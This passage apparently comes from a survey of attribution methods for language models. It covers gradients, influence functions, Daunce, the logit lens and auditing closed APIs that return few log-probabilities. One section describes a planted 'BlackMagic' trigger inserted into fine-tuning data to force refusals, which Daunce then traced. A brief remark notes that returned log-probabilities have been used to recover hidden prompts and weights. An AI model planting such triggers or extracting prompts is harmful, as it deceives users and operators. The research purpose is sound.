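The methods so far compare a model's outputs. They can show that a passage raised the probability of "Lyon", but not which part of the computation raised it or which training documents had made "Paris" so probable. With white-box access, researchers can also use gradients and attention weights to see which input tokens a prediction is sensitive to, influence functions to estimate how the prediction would differ without a given training example, and readings of intermediate layers to see where in the model an answer appears.

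### Which input tokens the output is sensitive to

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of an output with respect to an embedding measures how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Gradient attribution scores each input token by the size of its gradient. One ordinary run and one backward pass, which works back through the network from the output, give the gradients for all input tokens, whereas leave-one-out ablation takes a separate run for each token.

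Gradients and word removal measure different things, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and removing a word is a large change. With two possible answers, the slope of a probability p against its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.50 but only about 0.02 at p = 0.98. Suppose a passage raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.50 to 0.98. The probability has levelled off, so the passage may get a small gradient score even though removing it would lower the probability by 0.48. Researchers call this problem saturation. Taking the gradient of the log-odds instead avoids it in this example, but values inside the network can level off in the same way.

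Attention heads are the parts of the model that copy information between tokens. Each head assigns an attention weight to every token it reads from, and these weights add up to one. The model computes them in an ordinary run, so getting them takes almost no extra computation. But as Sarti and colleagues point out, they don't depend on which output a researcher wants to explain. If the model is choosing between "Paris" and "Lyon", the weights are the same for both answers. Researchers can calculate gradients for each answer separately, although a score based only on the gradients' size doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the answer's probability.

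### PECoRe: finding the word, then its cause

Sarti and colleagues developed PECoRe, which uses both a model's outputs and its internals. The first step compares output probabilities with and without context to find the generated words that depend on the context. The second step uses gradients to trace each of those words to particular words in the context. They compared the results of both steps with human labels for 250 English–French translations from film subtitles and 400 from a hand-crafted test set.

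They tried four measures for the first step:

- **KL divergence** between the two next-token distributions.
- **The log-probability gap** for the word in the translation.
- **The likelihood ratio**, p(with) / ( p(with) + p(without) ).
- **Context saliency**, the share of the total gradient that falls on context tokens when the output is the difference in the word's probability.

A word counted as context-dependent if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average for that example. KL did at least as well as the gap and the likelihood ratio, and context saliency did poorly.

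The likelihood ratio is the logistic function of the gap, so the two measures always rank words in the same order and can differ only in which words pass the threshold. For "Lyon" with the false passage, the gap is 2.56 and the ratio is 0.65 / 0.70, or 0.93. Saliency is a share, so it doesn't measure the size of the change. If every gradient were a tenth as large, the share would stay the same, and a word that the context barely affected could score as high as one that it reversed.

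The gap and the ratio worked well on sentences that the model translated correctly only with context, but less well on the full test sets. This is partly because human annotators had labeled some words as context-dependent that the model got right without context. The larger of two OpusMT translation models got 83% of the subtitle pronouns right with context, but only 58% right only with context. It got the other 25% right either way, for example because it defaults to the masculine, so context may hardly have changed their probabilities. For words with two meanings, such as "bow" (a weapon or a ribbon), the model got 38% right with context and 10% right only with context.

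The annotators had marked only gendered pronouns, so some real effects were also counted as errors. For example, the measures flagged formal "vous" and informal "toi" where the model had matched the earlier French sentences.

A high KL at a pronoun shows that the context affected it, but not which context word was responsible. PECoRe's second step therefore treats the KL as the output and calculates its gradient with respect to every context token, which requires the model's weights. Ablation could identify the word from outputs alone, but it would take one run for each context word.

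Gradients of the KL divergence and of the probability difference found the cause most reliably, though their accuracy varied widely between sentences. The researchers also tried the attention head that best matched the human labels on each test set. Its accuracy fell the most when the words to explain came from the first step instead of annotators.

PECoRe can suggest why a translation went wrong. In a passage about a king and Madam Elizabeth returning to Paris, one model used the feminine "elles" for the pair, although French uses the masculine "ils" for a mixed group. Using gradients, PECoRe attributed the error to "a mob of market women" in the previous sentence. In another passage, a match score of 26-00 became "26:00", which PECoRe attributed to a kick-off time of 10:00.

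These explanations are believable, which is what the human annotators' labels measure. A score can agree with those labels and still fail to predict what happens when the word is removed. The ContextCite tests described earlier measured the effect of removal directly, and neither gradients nor attention weights did better than 32 random removals.

### Which training examples shaped the answer

Removing a passage from the prompt changes the input but not the model's weights. Influence functions keep the prompt fixed and estimate how the weights, and therefore the answer, would differ if one training example had been missing. The two methods can give very different results for the same text. For example, a model may have learned from an encyclopedia article that Paris is the capital of France, so adding the article to the prompt may have little effect on its answer. CoDeC also concerns training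 data, but it tests for familiarity with a whole dataset and doesn't trace an answer to an example.

The formula multiplies three quantities:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the query, and L is the loss, such as the negative log-probability of the answer. The gradients (∇) are with respect to the model's weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average training loss curves in each direction. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, give a short derivation, which runs as follows:

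1. Give z slightly more weight in training by adding α · L(z) to the average loss.
2. The best weights then move by about −α · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z). They move least in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data holds them in place.
3. Multiply this movement by the query's gradient to get the change in the query's loss.
4. Removing one of n examples corresponds to α = −1/n, so it raises the query's loss by about I(z, q) / n.

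For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts θ for every input. Its loss is half the squared error, and its training data is 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best θ is the average, 3, and the Hessian H is 1. The gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 for the training example 6, and 3 − 4 = −1 for a query whose true value is 4. The influence is the product of these gradients divided by H, which is 3. Dividing by the number of training examples, removing the 6 should raise the query's loss by 3/4 = 0.75. Retraining without the 6 gives θ = 2, and the loss rises by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. The estimate has the right sign but is half the true size, because removing one of four examples is a large change. With thousands of examples, the error would be much smaller.

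Dagréou and colleagues use the same formula to study membership tests. An example's self-influence, I(z, z), estimates how much its own loss would rise if it had not been in the training data. Cross-influence is the effect of one example on another. If two training texts are similar, each keeps the other's loss low, so a test based on loss may not detect the removal of one. This is another form of the earlier problem of telling whether a model saw a text or only similar ones.

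### Broken assumptions and approximations

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. Researchers can adjust the Hessian to make the formula work, but then it no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the example. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), it approximates the proximal Bregman response, roughly how the model would change if it had to fit the example less well while keeping its weights and other predictions close to their current values.

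Even an exact leave-one-out result can mislead, because random choices in retraining can change a prediction more than removing one example does. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* also warns that influence functions may miss a group of redundant sentences when only removing the whole group would have a measurable effect. This redundancy in the training data causes the same problem as the two passages that both name Lyon.

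The Hessian is also far too large to calculate. For a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations:

- **GradSim** leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly.
- **TrackStar** compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how their components vary together.
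- **K-FAC** approximates the curvature of each layer as a product of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹² entries with 2 million. (The researchers applied it to compressed gradients.)

All three need the gradient of every training example they score, and TrackStar and K-FAC need another pass over the training data to estimate the curvature. A refinement called EK-FAC makes influence functions practical for models with billions of weights. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) shows this by using EK-FAC to find and suppress toxic training examples. It applies the formula to the log-likelihood of a completion given a prompt, which fixed-text scoring also measures.

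### Do they find the right examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences containing the pattern. They did the same for facts, removing sentences that mention both entities in the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and some that mention only one. They kept the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then checked whether influence functions traced these items back to the removed sentences.

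Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table shows the share of the top ten that contained the pattern or fact, using the best approximation in each case, alongside the share for BM25, a standard keyword search.

| Correct and incorrect version | Share of top ten | BM25 |
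|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | At most 51% | About equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | At most 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. For "himself" and "anymore", the ranking worked only when the researchers also supplied the incorrect sentence. Someone explaining an ordinary answer often has no such sentence to compare it with.

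A low share does not necessarily mean the method failed. Many of the other sentences K-FAC selected contained part of the pattern, and a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. But 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and the researchers attribute this to how they scale the gradients. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on well-documented Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the models must have learned many answers in less direct ways.

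The study judged relevance by what the sentences contained. It did not retrain the models without the top-ranked sentences, which would have separated indirect evidence from plain errors. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* comes closer to that test, with 270 models trained on data with different groups of sentences missing. But its models had only 67 million weights, and according to the paper, influence scores may not predict the size of the effect.

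Influence functions take much more computation than measuring the effect of a passage in the prompt, which needs only two runs of the model. Repeating all the experiments in *Under the Influence*, including training, would take about 730 hours on a GPU, even though the models were small and the researchers scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences. Access is a larger obstacle, because influence functions need both the model's weights and its training data, and most developers don't publish the data.

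### Daunce: estimating influence through an interface

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, avoid both gradients and the Hessian. They fine-tune K copies of a model on random subsets of the data, each with small random changes to the training objective, and record every copy's loss on each training example and each query. The score is the covariance of the two losses:

score(z, q) = Σₖ ( Lₖ(z) − L̄(z) ) · ( Lₖ(q) − L̄(q) ) / (K − 1)

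Lₖ is the loss of copy k, and L̄ is the average over all copies. Suppose three copies have losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 on a training example, and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on the query. The losses rise together, and their covariance is 0.02. If the query's losses were in the opposite order, the covariance would be −0.02.

The covariance approximates the influence formula because the random changes move the weights furthest in directions that the training data constrains least. The inverse Hessian describes the same directions, so the losses reflect its effect without anyone calculating it.

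The researchers tested Daunce on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, using the linear datamodeling score described earlier. Here the score compares the predicted and actual effects of training on different subsets of the data. Daunce did about as well as EK-FAC but scored only 0.130. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.16, so adding more copies would help little.

The Daunce paper also tests the method on language models by removing the examples it ranked highest from the 20,000 used in fine-tuning and measuring how much accuracy fell. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell further than it did after removing the examples chosen by LoGra, a gradient-based method. On instruction-following with Llama 3.1 8B, Daunce did slightly worse than LoGra when 5,000 examples were removed and better when more were removed. This test checks whether the chosen examples affected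 the model, which a comparison with human labels does not.

A simpler version of Daunce leaves out the part of the training objective that needs gradients, so it can run on a commercial model whose interface allows fine-tuning and returns losses or token probabilities. Pan, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, on 5,000 exam questions. They had inserted the word "BlackMagic" into 500 of these questions and replaced the answers with a fixed refusal. When the word triggered a refusal in testing, the training examples that Daunce ranked highest consistently included altered ones.

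The researchers describe this as the first training data attribution on proprietary language models. However, they traced data they had supplied themselves, not the data OpenAI used to build the models. One in ten examples contained the trigger, and a text search for "BlackMagic" would have found them all. The paper shows only a few examples from the OpenAI models, and it measures accuracy under restricted access only for images. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can run through an interface, but not how accurate it is when run that way.

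### Why final logits add nothing

"Logits" can refer to two different things in this field. The first is the raw scores z at the model's output, which the softmax function turns into probabilities:

p(v) = e^z(v) / Σᵤ e^z(u), so ln p(v) = z(v) − ln Σᵤ e^z(u)

The last term is the same for every token at a given position. Each log-probability therefore equals the logit minus a constant, and the difference between any two tokens is the same on both scales. Adding 10 to every logit changes no probability. Someone who has the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary learns nothing more about the prediction from the final logits.

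The constant does matter when comparing two runs, because each run has its own. If a passage raises the logit of "Lyon" by 1 and every other logit by 3, the probability of "Lyon" falls even though its logit rises. Subtracting a token's raw logits in the two runs therefore doesn't give the difference in log-probability. The change in the constant must also be subtracted, and calculating it requires the logits of the whole vocabulary.

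### Reading the layers in between

The second use of the word refers to scores calculated partway through the model. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to produce the logits. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step to the vector from an earlier layer:

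logits at layer ℓ = W · norm(x at layer ℓ)

The result is a next-token distribution for every layer, as if the model had stopped there. These distributions can show intermediate predictions that the output probabilities don't. For example, when Qwen2 1.5B answers that a mosquito has two wings, the most probable token in some of the upper layers is the Chinese word for "wings", and the English word replaces it later.

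The logit lens assumes that earlier layers store information in the same form as the last one, which may not be true, especially near the input. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) adds a small trained conversion for each layer to correct for the difference. Both lenses require access to the model's internal vectors and output matrix.

### From a sentence to the parts of the model

The mosquito example comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*. Their method, ARC-JSD, begins with outputs alone. It removes one context sentence at a time, scores the fixed answer, and adds up the JSD over the answer's tokens:

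score(i) = Σₜ JSD( P(· | c, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), P(· | c without sᵢ, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The method selects the sentence with the highest score. For the mosquito answer, this is the sentence that mentions "a pair of wings", and the word "two" contributes most to its score.

The researchers tested ARC-JSD on three question sets in which annotators had marked the supporting sentences. They report that it chose a marked sentence more often than ContextCite and two methods based on model internals, by about 10.7% on average. JSD did poorly in Bouke's detector, but that detector had a different task, so the results don't conflict. The researchers didn't compare ARC-JSD with plain leave-one-out ablation using the log-probability gap, so the improvement may come from removing sentences one at a time rather than from using JSD.

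Li and colleagues suggest that if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, the software should report that the model used no passage. Because ARC-JSD removes only one sentence at a time, a fact that appears twice in the context could trigger that report by mistake.

The paper's compute comparison also needs correcting. It estimates ContextCite's compute as the square of the number of calls, which ignores the length of the context. By that formula, ContextCite with 256 calls uses 7.5 times as much compute as ARC-JSD on the longest question set, where contexts average 94 sentences. But each ContextCite call processes only about half the context, and ARC-JSD makes one call per sentence. Measured by the amount of text processed, ContextCite uses about 1.4 times as much compute as ARC-JSD with 256 calls, and about a sixth as much with 32.

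The second stage requires access to the model's weights. The researchers apply the logit lens to the output of every attention head and every feed-forward layer (the part of each block that processes tokens separately), first with the chosen sentence and then without it, and calculate the JSD between the two results for each component. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the upper layers, and the highest-scoring feed-forward layers were the middle and upper ones. This may be partly because the logit lens is more reliable near the output.

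Disabling parts of the model is a better test. In Qwen2 1.5B, disabling higher-scoring heads or layers reduced attribution accuracy more. When the researchers masked the ten highest-scoring heads in each model, the average JSD of the answers was 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. This difference is modest, given the spread of 0.76 in the random results. The researchers also compared the JSD ranking of the layers with a second ranking, but the paper reports rank correlations between 6.65 and 8.06. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so this check provides little evidence as it stands.

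In another experiment, they weakened the top five heads and feed-forward layers of Qwen2 7B when these seemed to push the answer in the wrong direction. On 200 questions, the share of answers that contradicted the truth despite correct evidence fell from 13.4% to 8.2%. Weakening random parts lowered it only to 12.7%, which is about nine more such answers than with the targeted method.

### An answer that leads and then loses

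*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit lens to measure how probable the answer from the context is at each layer. In several models, this probability rose through the middle layers, then levelled off or fell. In one example, the context supports "Google", which is the most probable answer at layer 26, but the model outputs "Apple".

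They also calculated a KL divergence at every layer between the model's internal state with the context and with only the question. This divergence rose and fell much as the information about the answer did, so it can identify a useful layer even when the right answer is unknown. Their method, CaLE, then strengthens that layer, either by multiplying its vector by 3 or 5 or by adding the vector to later layers.

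The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CounterFact, a set of factual questions with supplied context. "Early exit" reads the answer directly from the best layer, CAD is the context-aware decoding described earlier, and CaLE is the multiplying version. The researchers chose CaLE's layer using separate questions with known answers.

| Model | Ordinary | Early exit | CAD | CaLE | CaLE and CAD |
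|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.3 | 70.8 | 63.7 | 75.0 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 77.7 |

The success of early exit is good evidence that the middle layers contain answers that don't reach the output. CaLE also did less harm than CAD on questions where the context agreed with what the model had learned in training. Llama 2 7B scored 90.9% on these with ordinary decoding, 91.3% with CaLE and 79.5% with CAD.

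Comparing outputs might still have detected the effect of the context in the "Google" example. If the context raised the final probability of "Google", its log-probability gap would be positive even though "Apple" remained more probable. Only the internal logits show that "Google" ranked above "Apple" at an earlier layer.

### Where outputs and internals disagree

The methods differ in the questions they answer and in what they require:

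| Method | Question | Access | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, KL or JSD | Did the supplied text change the output? | Output probabilities | Two runs, plus one for each part removed | Single removals miss repeated facts |
| Gradient attribution | Which input tokens is the output sensitive to? | Weights | One run and one backward pass per output explained | Small changes may not predict removal |
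| Attention weights | Which tokens does the model read from? | Activations | Part of an ordinary run | Same weights for every candidate answer |
| Influence functions | Which training examples shaped the answer? | Weights and training data | Gradients for every example scored | Assumptions rarely hold, and groups of similar examples may be missed |
| Daunce | Which fine-tuning examples shaped the answer? | Fine-tuning and losses | Many fine-tuned copies | Covers only data the researcher has |
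| Logit lens | At which layer does an answer appear? | Weights and activations | One run | Can misread early layers |

Output comparisons miss effects that cancel out inside the model. Suppose the false passage causes one layer to raise the logit of "Lyon" by 2 and a later layer to lower it by 2. The final distribution is the same with and without the passage, so the gap, the KL and the JSD are all zero. The logit lens could show the rise and the fall. This may matter to a developer, because the two effects might not cancel if the question were worded differently, and the passage could then change the answer. Zero is still the right result for someone who only wants to know whether the passage changed this particular answer.

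A high internal score doesn't establish that a head or layer affects the output, because later layers may ignore or reverse its contribution. An answer readable at layer 26 may have no effect on the output, and removing a token with a large gradient may change little. Testing for an effect requires changing the text, or the part of the model, and running the model again. For the pronoun that PECoRe traced to "market women", the test would be to change that phrase to "market traders", translate the text again and check whether the model goes back to "ils".

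## Proprietary models that return few probabilities or none

When a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders can't use gradients, influence functions or intermediate logits. Comparing output probabilities requires much less access, but the API still has to return them, and the APIs for several of the newest models don't.

### What the APIs return

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support log-probabilities, and users can't set its temperature or turn off its reasoning. The entries for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models, which followed between September and November, don't mention log-probabilities, so these models may or may not return them. The Decisions API, generally available since 22 October, gives "typed answers" to up to 400 questions per request. It would suit these comparisons well if it also returned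 a probability for each answer, but the changelog mentions only the answers.

OpenAI's older models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 return log-probabilities, but OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for all three. Support varies among later models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported getting the log-probability of each generated token from GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4. Requests for two or more alternatives per token worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on the other three. A later request for 20 alternatives succeeded on GPT-5.4 and failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

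Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, demonstrated them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with up to 20 alternatives per token. A year later they were missing from newer models. J_Kvt asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. J_Kvt reported that 2.5 Flash still did. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, and this one doesn't cover Gemini 4.

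Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) report in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* that Anthropic's Claude API does not return token log-probabilities. They list Cohere's chat API among those that do.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the broadest count of endpoints that return log-probabilities, where an endpoint is one model at one provider. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. These included all of xAI's available models, some of OpenAI's, and open-weight models from families such as DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Azure and Fireworks listed five tokens per position, xAI listed eight, and the others listed 20. The figures for xAI and DeepSeek date from 2025, and either company may have changed its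 policy since, as Google did.

Neither OpenAI's changelog nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason for the change. One possible reason is secrecy. Chauvin and colleagues point out that other researchers have used returned log-probabilities to recover hidden prompts and part of a model's weights.

### Only the model's own words get a score

Even an API that returns log-probabilities may not let users score a fixed text. OpenAI returns them only for the tokens the model writes. Users can submit a draft of the expected answer through a setting for predicted outputs, but this speeds up the response and doesn't score the draft.

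Suppose a model writes "Lyon, according to the text" with the false passage and "Paris, on the Seine" without it. If "Lyon" appears among the alternatives returned for the first token of the second answer, an auditor can compare its probability in the two runs. From the second token on, the probabilities also depend on the words already written, which differ between the runs, so they are no longer directly comparable.

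An auditor can get around this with prefill, the feature that the single-token contamination audit relied on. The auditor supplies the first part of the fixed answer, requests one more token, and looks for the real next token in the returned list. Scoring a ten-token answer with and without context then takes 20 calls instead of two, and the method works only if each token is probable enough to appear in the list.

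Dong suggests a simpler score for systems that answer from retrieved documents, the average log-probability of whatever answer the model writes. In a demonstration with an invented knowledge base, the score was highest when the system retrieved the right documents. But the model may write different answers with and without documents, and the score then compares its confidence in one answer with its confidence in another. Given the false passage, the model in the running example answers "Lyon" with a log-probability of −0.43. Without the passage, it answers "Paris" with −0.11. The passage therefore lowers the score, although it makes "Lyon" thirteen times as probable. A model without documents would also score well if it confidently replied that it didn't know.

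### Lists that leave out the tail

Suppose the answer is a single token that has a probability of 0.40 with the context. Without the context, it is not among the 20 tokens that the API lists, and the twentieth has a probability of 0.0004. The missing token can't be more probable than that, so the log-probability gap is at least ln(0.40/0.0004), or 6.9 nats, but it could be 8 or 15. If the token is missing from both lists, the auditor can't tell whether the context made it more or less probable.

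Chauvin and colleagues replace a missing value with the lowest one in the list. This is a cautious choice for detecting changes in a model, as they do, because it tends to understate how far a token's probability fell. But it makes the largest effects look smaller when gaps are averaged over many answers. Dropping the incomplete cases could be worse, because answers that depend heavily on the context are especially likely to be missing from the context-free list.

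Truncation leaves KL(with ‖ without) much more uncertain than the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The token above contributes at least 0.40 × 6.9, or 2.8 nats, to the KL divergence, with no upper limit. It contributes between 0.137 and 0.139 nats to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whatever its true probability without the context.

A similar limit applies to all the missing tokens together. Let u be the probability, in the run with context, of all tokens that do not appear in both lists, and let v be the same for the context-free run. Those tokens add at most

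½ · (u + v) · ln 2

to the JSD. If u and v are both 2%, the auditor knows the JSD to within 0.014 nats. JSD was worse than the gap at finding unsupported sentences, but it survives a short list much better.

### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

The developers of many recent models hide the chain of thought that precedes the answer. The probability of an answer y is then an average over all the reasoning r that the model might have produced:

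p(y | q, c) = Σᵣ p(r | q, c) · p(y | q, c, r)

If the API returns a log-probability for the answer, that value is conditional on the particular reasoning generated in that call, so it gives only the last factor in the formula. Comparing results with and without context requires the answer's probability averaged over the reasoning the model could generate.

An answer's probability after one chain of thought can differ greatly from its average over many. Suppose 60% of the model's chains of thought conclude that the capital is Lyon when it has the false passage, and 5% do so without it. The rest conclude that it is Paris. The model then gives the city it settled on a probability of 0.99 and the other city 0.01. An auditor who gets "Lyon" in both runs sees 0.99 twice and calculates a gap of zero. But the average probability of "Lyon" is 0.598 with the passage and 0.059 without it, so the true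 gap is 2.3 nats. The auditor misses this gap because the passage affected the reasoning, and the API returned only the probability of the answer that followed.

Turning reasoning off removes this problem on models that allow it. OpenAI allows it for GPT-5.6 but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, which doesn't support the "minimal" reasoning setting either. The results then describe the model without reasoning, which may use its context differently from the version most people use.

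### Identical calls return different numbers

Comparing two calls also assumes that repeating the same call would return the same probabilities, but with commercial APIs it doesn't. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks in August 2025, and each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. The probabilities themselves vary, separately from the random choice of tokens. One cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the arithmetic. Another is that successive requests may run on different hardware. OpenAI has a seed setting intended to make repeated calls agree, but it has deprecated the setting and does not guarantee the result.

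An auditor therefore needs to measure the noise floor, which is how much the numbers vary when the prompt stays the same. Suppose the log-probability of "Paris" varies between identical calls with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The difference between two single calls then has a standard deviation of 0.07 nats, almost as large as the 0.09 gap from the true passage. Averaging ten calls of each kind reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.02.

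Chauvin and colleagues' test for changes in a model can also compare two prompts:

1. Make N calls of each kind, asking for a single token of output.
2. Average each listed token's log-probability within each group.
3. Take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle all 2N results into two random groups many times, and recalculate the difference each time.
5. Report the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. A small share means that noise is an unlikely explanation.

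The researchers tried this with N = 10 on five open models and 290 altered versions of them, mixing in other users' prompts to imitate the noise of a busy server. The test separated original from altered models with an average AUC of 0.915 and could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Because the prompt and output are so short, making one of these calls every hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

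Averaging does not help if the provider changes the model halfway through an experiment. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They counted a change only if the average difference between two adjacent windows of 24 calls was more than 1.0 nat and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level. They would have missed smaller changes, such as a shift of 0.5 nats, which could easily hide the effect of a passage. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models and none involved the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

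No provider confirmed any of these changes. Of the providers the researchers had asked about earlier suspected changes, two would not discuss the details and two did not reply. The cause could have been new software, different hardware, lower numerical precision or a different model. An auditor can guard against all of these by alternating calls with and without the context.

### What can replace the missing probabilities

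Several substitutes for fixed-text scoring require less from the API. The table gives the rough cost of comparing one short answer with and without a passage, excluding any repeats to measure noise.

| Substitute | What it needs | Calls to the API | What it no longer measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | First-token log-probabilities | 2 | How likely the model is to write the answer |
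| Biased choice between two answers | Token bias and a fixed temperature of zero | About 20 | Movement towards any third answer |
| Repeated sampling | Text | Hundreds or thousands | Changes among rare answers |
| Comparison of sampled texts | Text and an embedding model | Dozens or more | Which answer gained |
| Open model as scorer | The finished answer | None | Whether the proprietary model used the passage |

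### A forced yes or no

Liao and colleagues audited AI agents by scoring fixed actions on open models, but they could not do this on closed ones. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they instead showed the model the context and a proposed tool or argument, and asked whether the context supported it. The score was ln P(yes) − ln P(no) for the first token of the answer. The other closed services they tried rejected the request or returned no usable log-probabilities.

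They then removed the invalid evidence, which came from sources without authority and favoured a rival answer, and recorded how far the score moved in either direction. They compared cases where invalid evidence had accounted for a high share of the interactions measured in open models with cases where it had accounted for a low share. The table gives the average change.

| Model | Low share | High share |
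|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.976 | 3.690 |
| GPT-4o | 1.454 | 1.410 |

GPT-4o mini's scores changed more in the high-share cases, while GPT-4o's changed by about the same amount in both groups. The GPT-4o result does not show that the yes-or-no question fails on that model, because even a perfect substitute for direct scoring might have found no difference. On open models, interaction shares hardly predicted the effect of removing invalid evidence, even with direct scoring. In a similar comparison, scores changed by 0.14 less in high-share cases than in low-share ones for Qwen3 30B, and by 0.82 more for Mistral Small 24B.

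A more useful check compared the yes-or-no question with direct scoring on those two open models, which allow both. Across 60 cases, the shares of invalid evidence from the two methods correlated at 0.73 for Qwen3 30B and 0.76 for Mistral Small 24B. The yes-or-no question therefore captures much of the difference between cases, but it isn't precise enough to replace a direct score for a single case.

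The question also changes the task from writing an answer to judging one. A model may answer "no" when asked whether a passage supports "Lyon" and still write "Lyon" when asked for the capital. A question about what the text supports makes no sense without a passage, so the auditor has to ask something like "Is Lyon the capital of France?" in both runs. This measures how likely the model is to call the statement true.

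Short lists matter less here because "yes" and "no" are usually near the top, but Liao and colleagues still had to drop five GPT-4o mini results for one wording of the question because one of the two words was missing from the list.

### Tipping the balance between two answers

Some APIs let users add a constant to a chosen token's logit before the model picks its next token. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to get information about hidden probabilities from the generated text alone.

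The model has to choose between two labels, for example A for Lyon and B for Paris, and the software always takes the more probable one. To find out whether A's probability is at least t, the auditor adds this constant to A's logit:

b = −ln( t / (1 − t) )

For t = 0.8, the constant is −1.39. The model answers A only if A's original probability was at least 0.8, because otherwise the constant makes B more likely. Each call halves the range in which the probability can lie, so ten calls narrow it to a width of about 0.001. Estimating the probability with and without the passage takes 20 calls.

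To avoid that expense, Plaud and colleagues make one call per question, with a random threshold, and estimate averages over a dataset. One such average is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes. Making only one call per question adds at most 1/(3N) to the variance of the estimate for N questions. With 1,000 questions, this added variance alone corresponds to a standard error of at most about 0.018. That is accurate enough for averages, but a single random threshold provides very little information about how a passage affects one answer.

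The method allows only two answers, so it would miss a passage that shifted probability from Paris to Marseille. It also relies on the software always picking the most probable token. Users normally ensure this by setting the temperature to zero, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature. Hidden reasoning would also break the method, because the label would depend on reasoning that differs from call to call.

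### Counting answers

An auditor with text-only access can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Kumar and colleagues did this for "she" and "he" in their study of irrelevant pronouns. With 1,000 sampled answers from each run, the estimated gap for Lyon under the false passage would be 2.56 nats, give or take about 0.27. With 100 from each, the margin would be about 0.9.

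Rare answers are the weak point. If an answer never appears in n draws, the 95% upper limit on its probability is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

This is roughly 3/n, so an answer that never appears in 1,000 draws could still have a probability near 0.003. Suppose an answer appears 400 times in 1,000 draws with the context and never in 1,000 draws without it. The gap is then at least about ln(0.40/0.003), or 4.9 nats. In the earlier example, the list of 20 tokens gave a higher minimum, 6.9 nats, from a single pair of calls.

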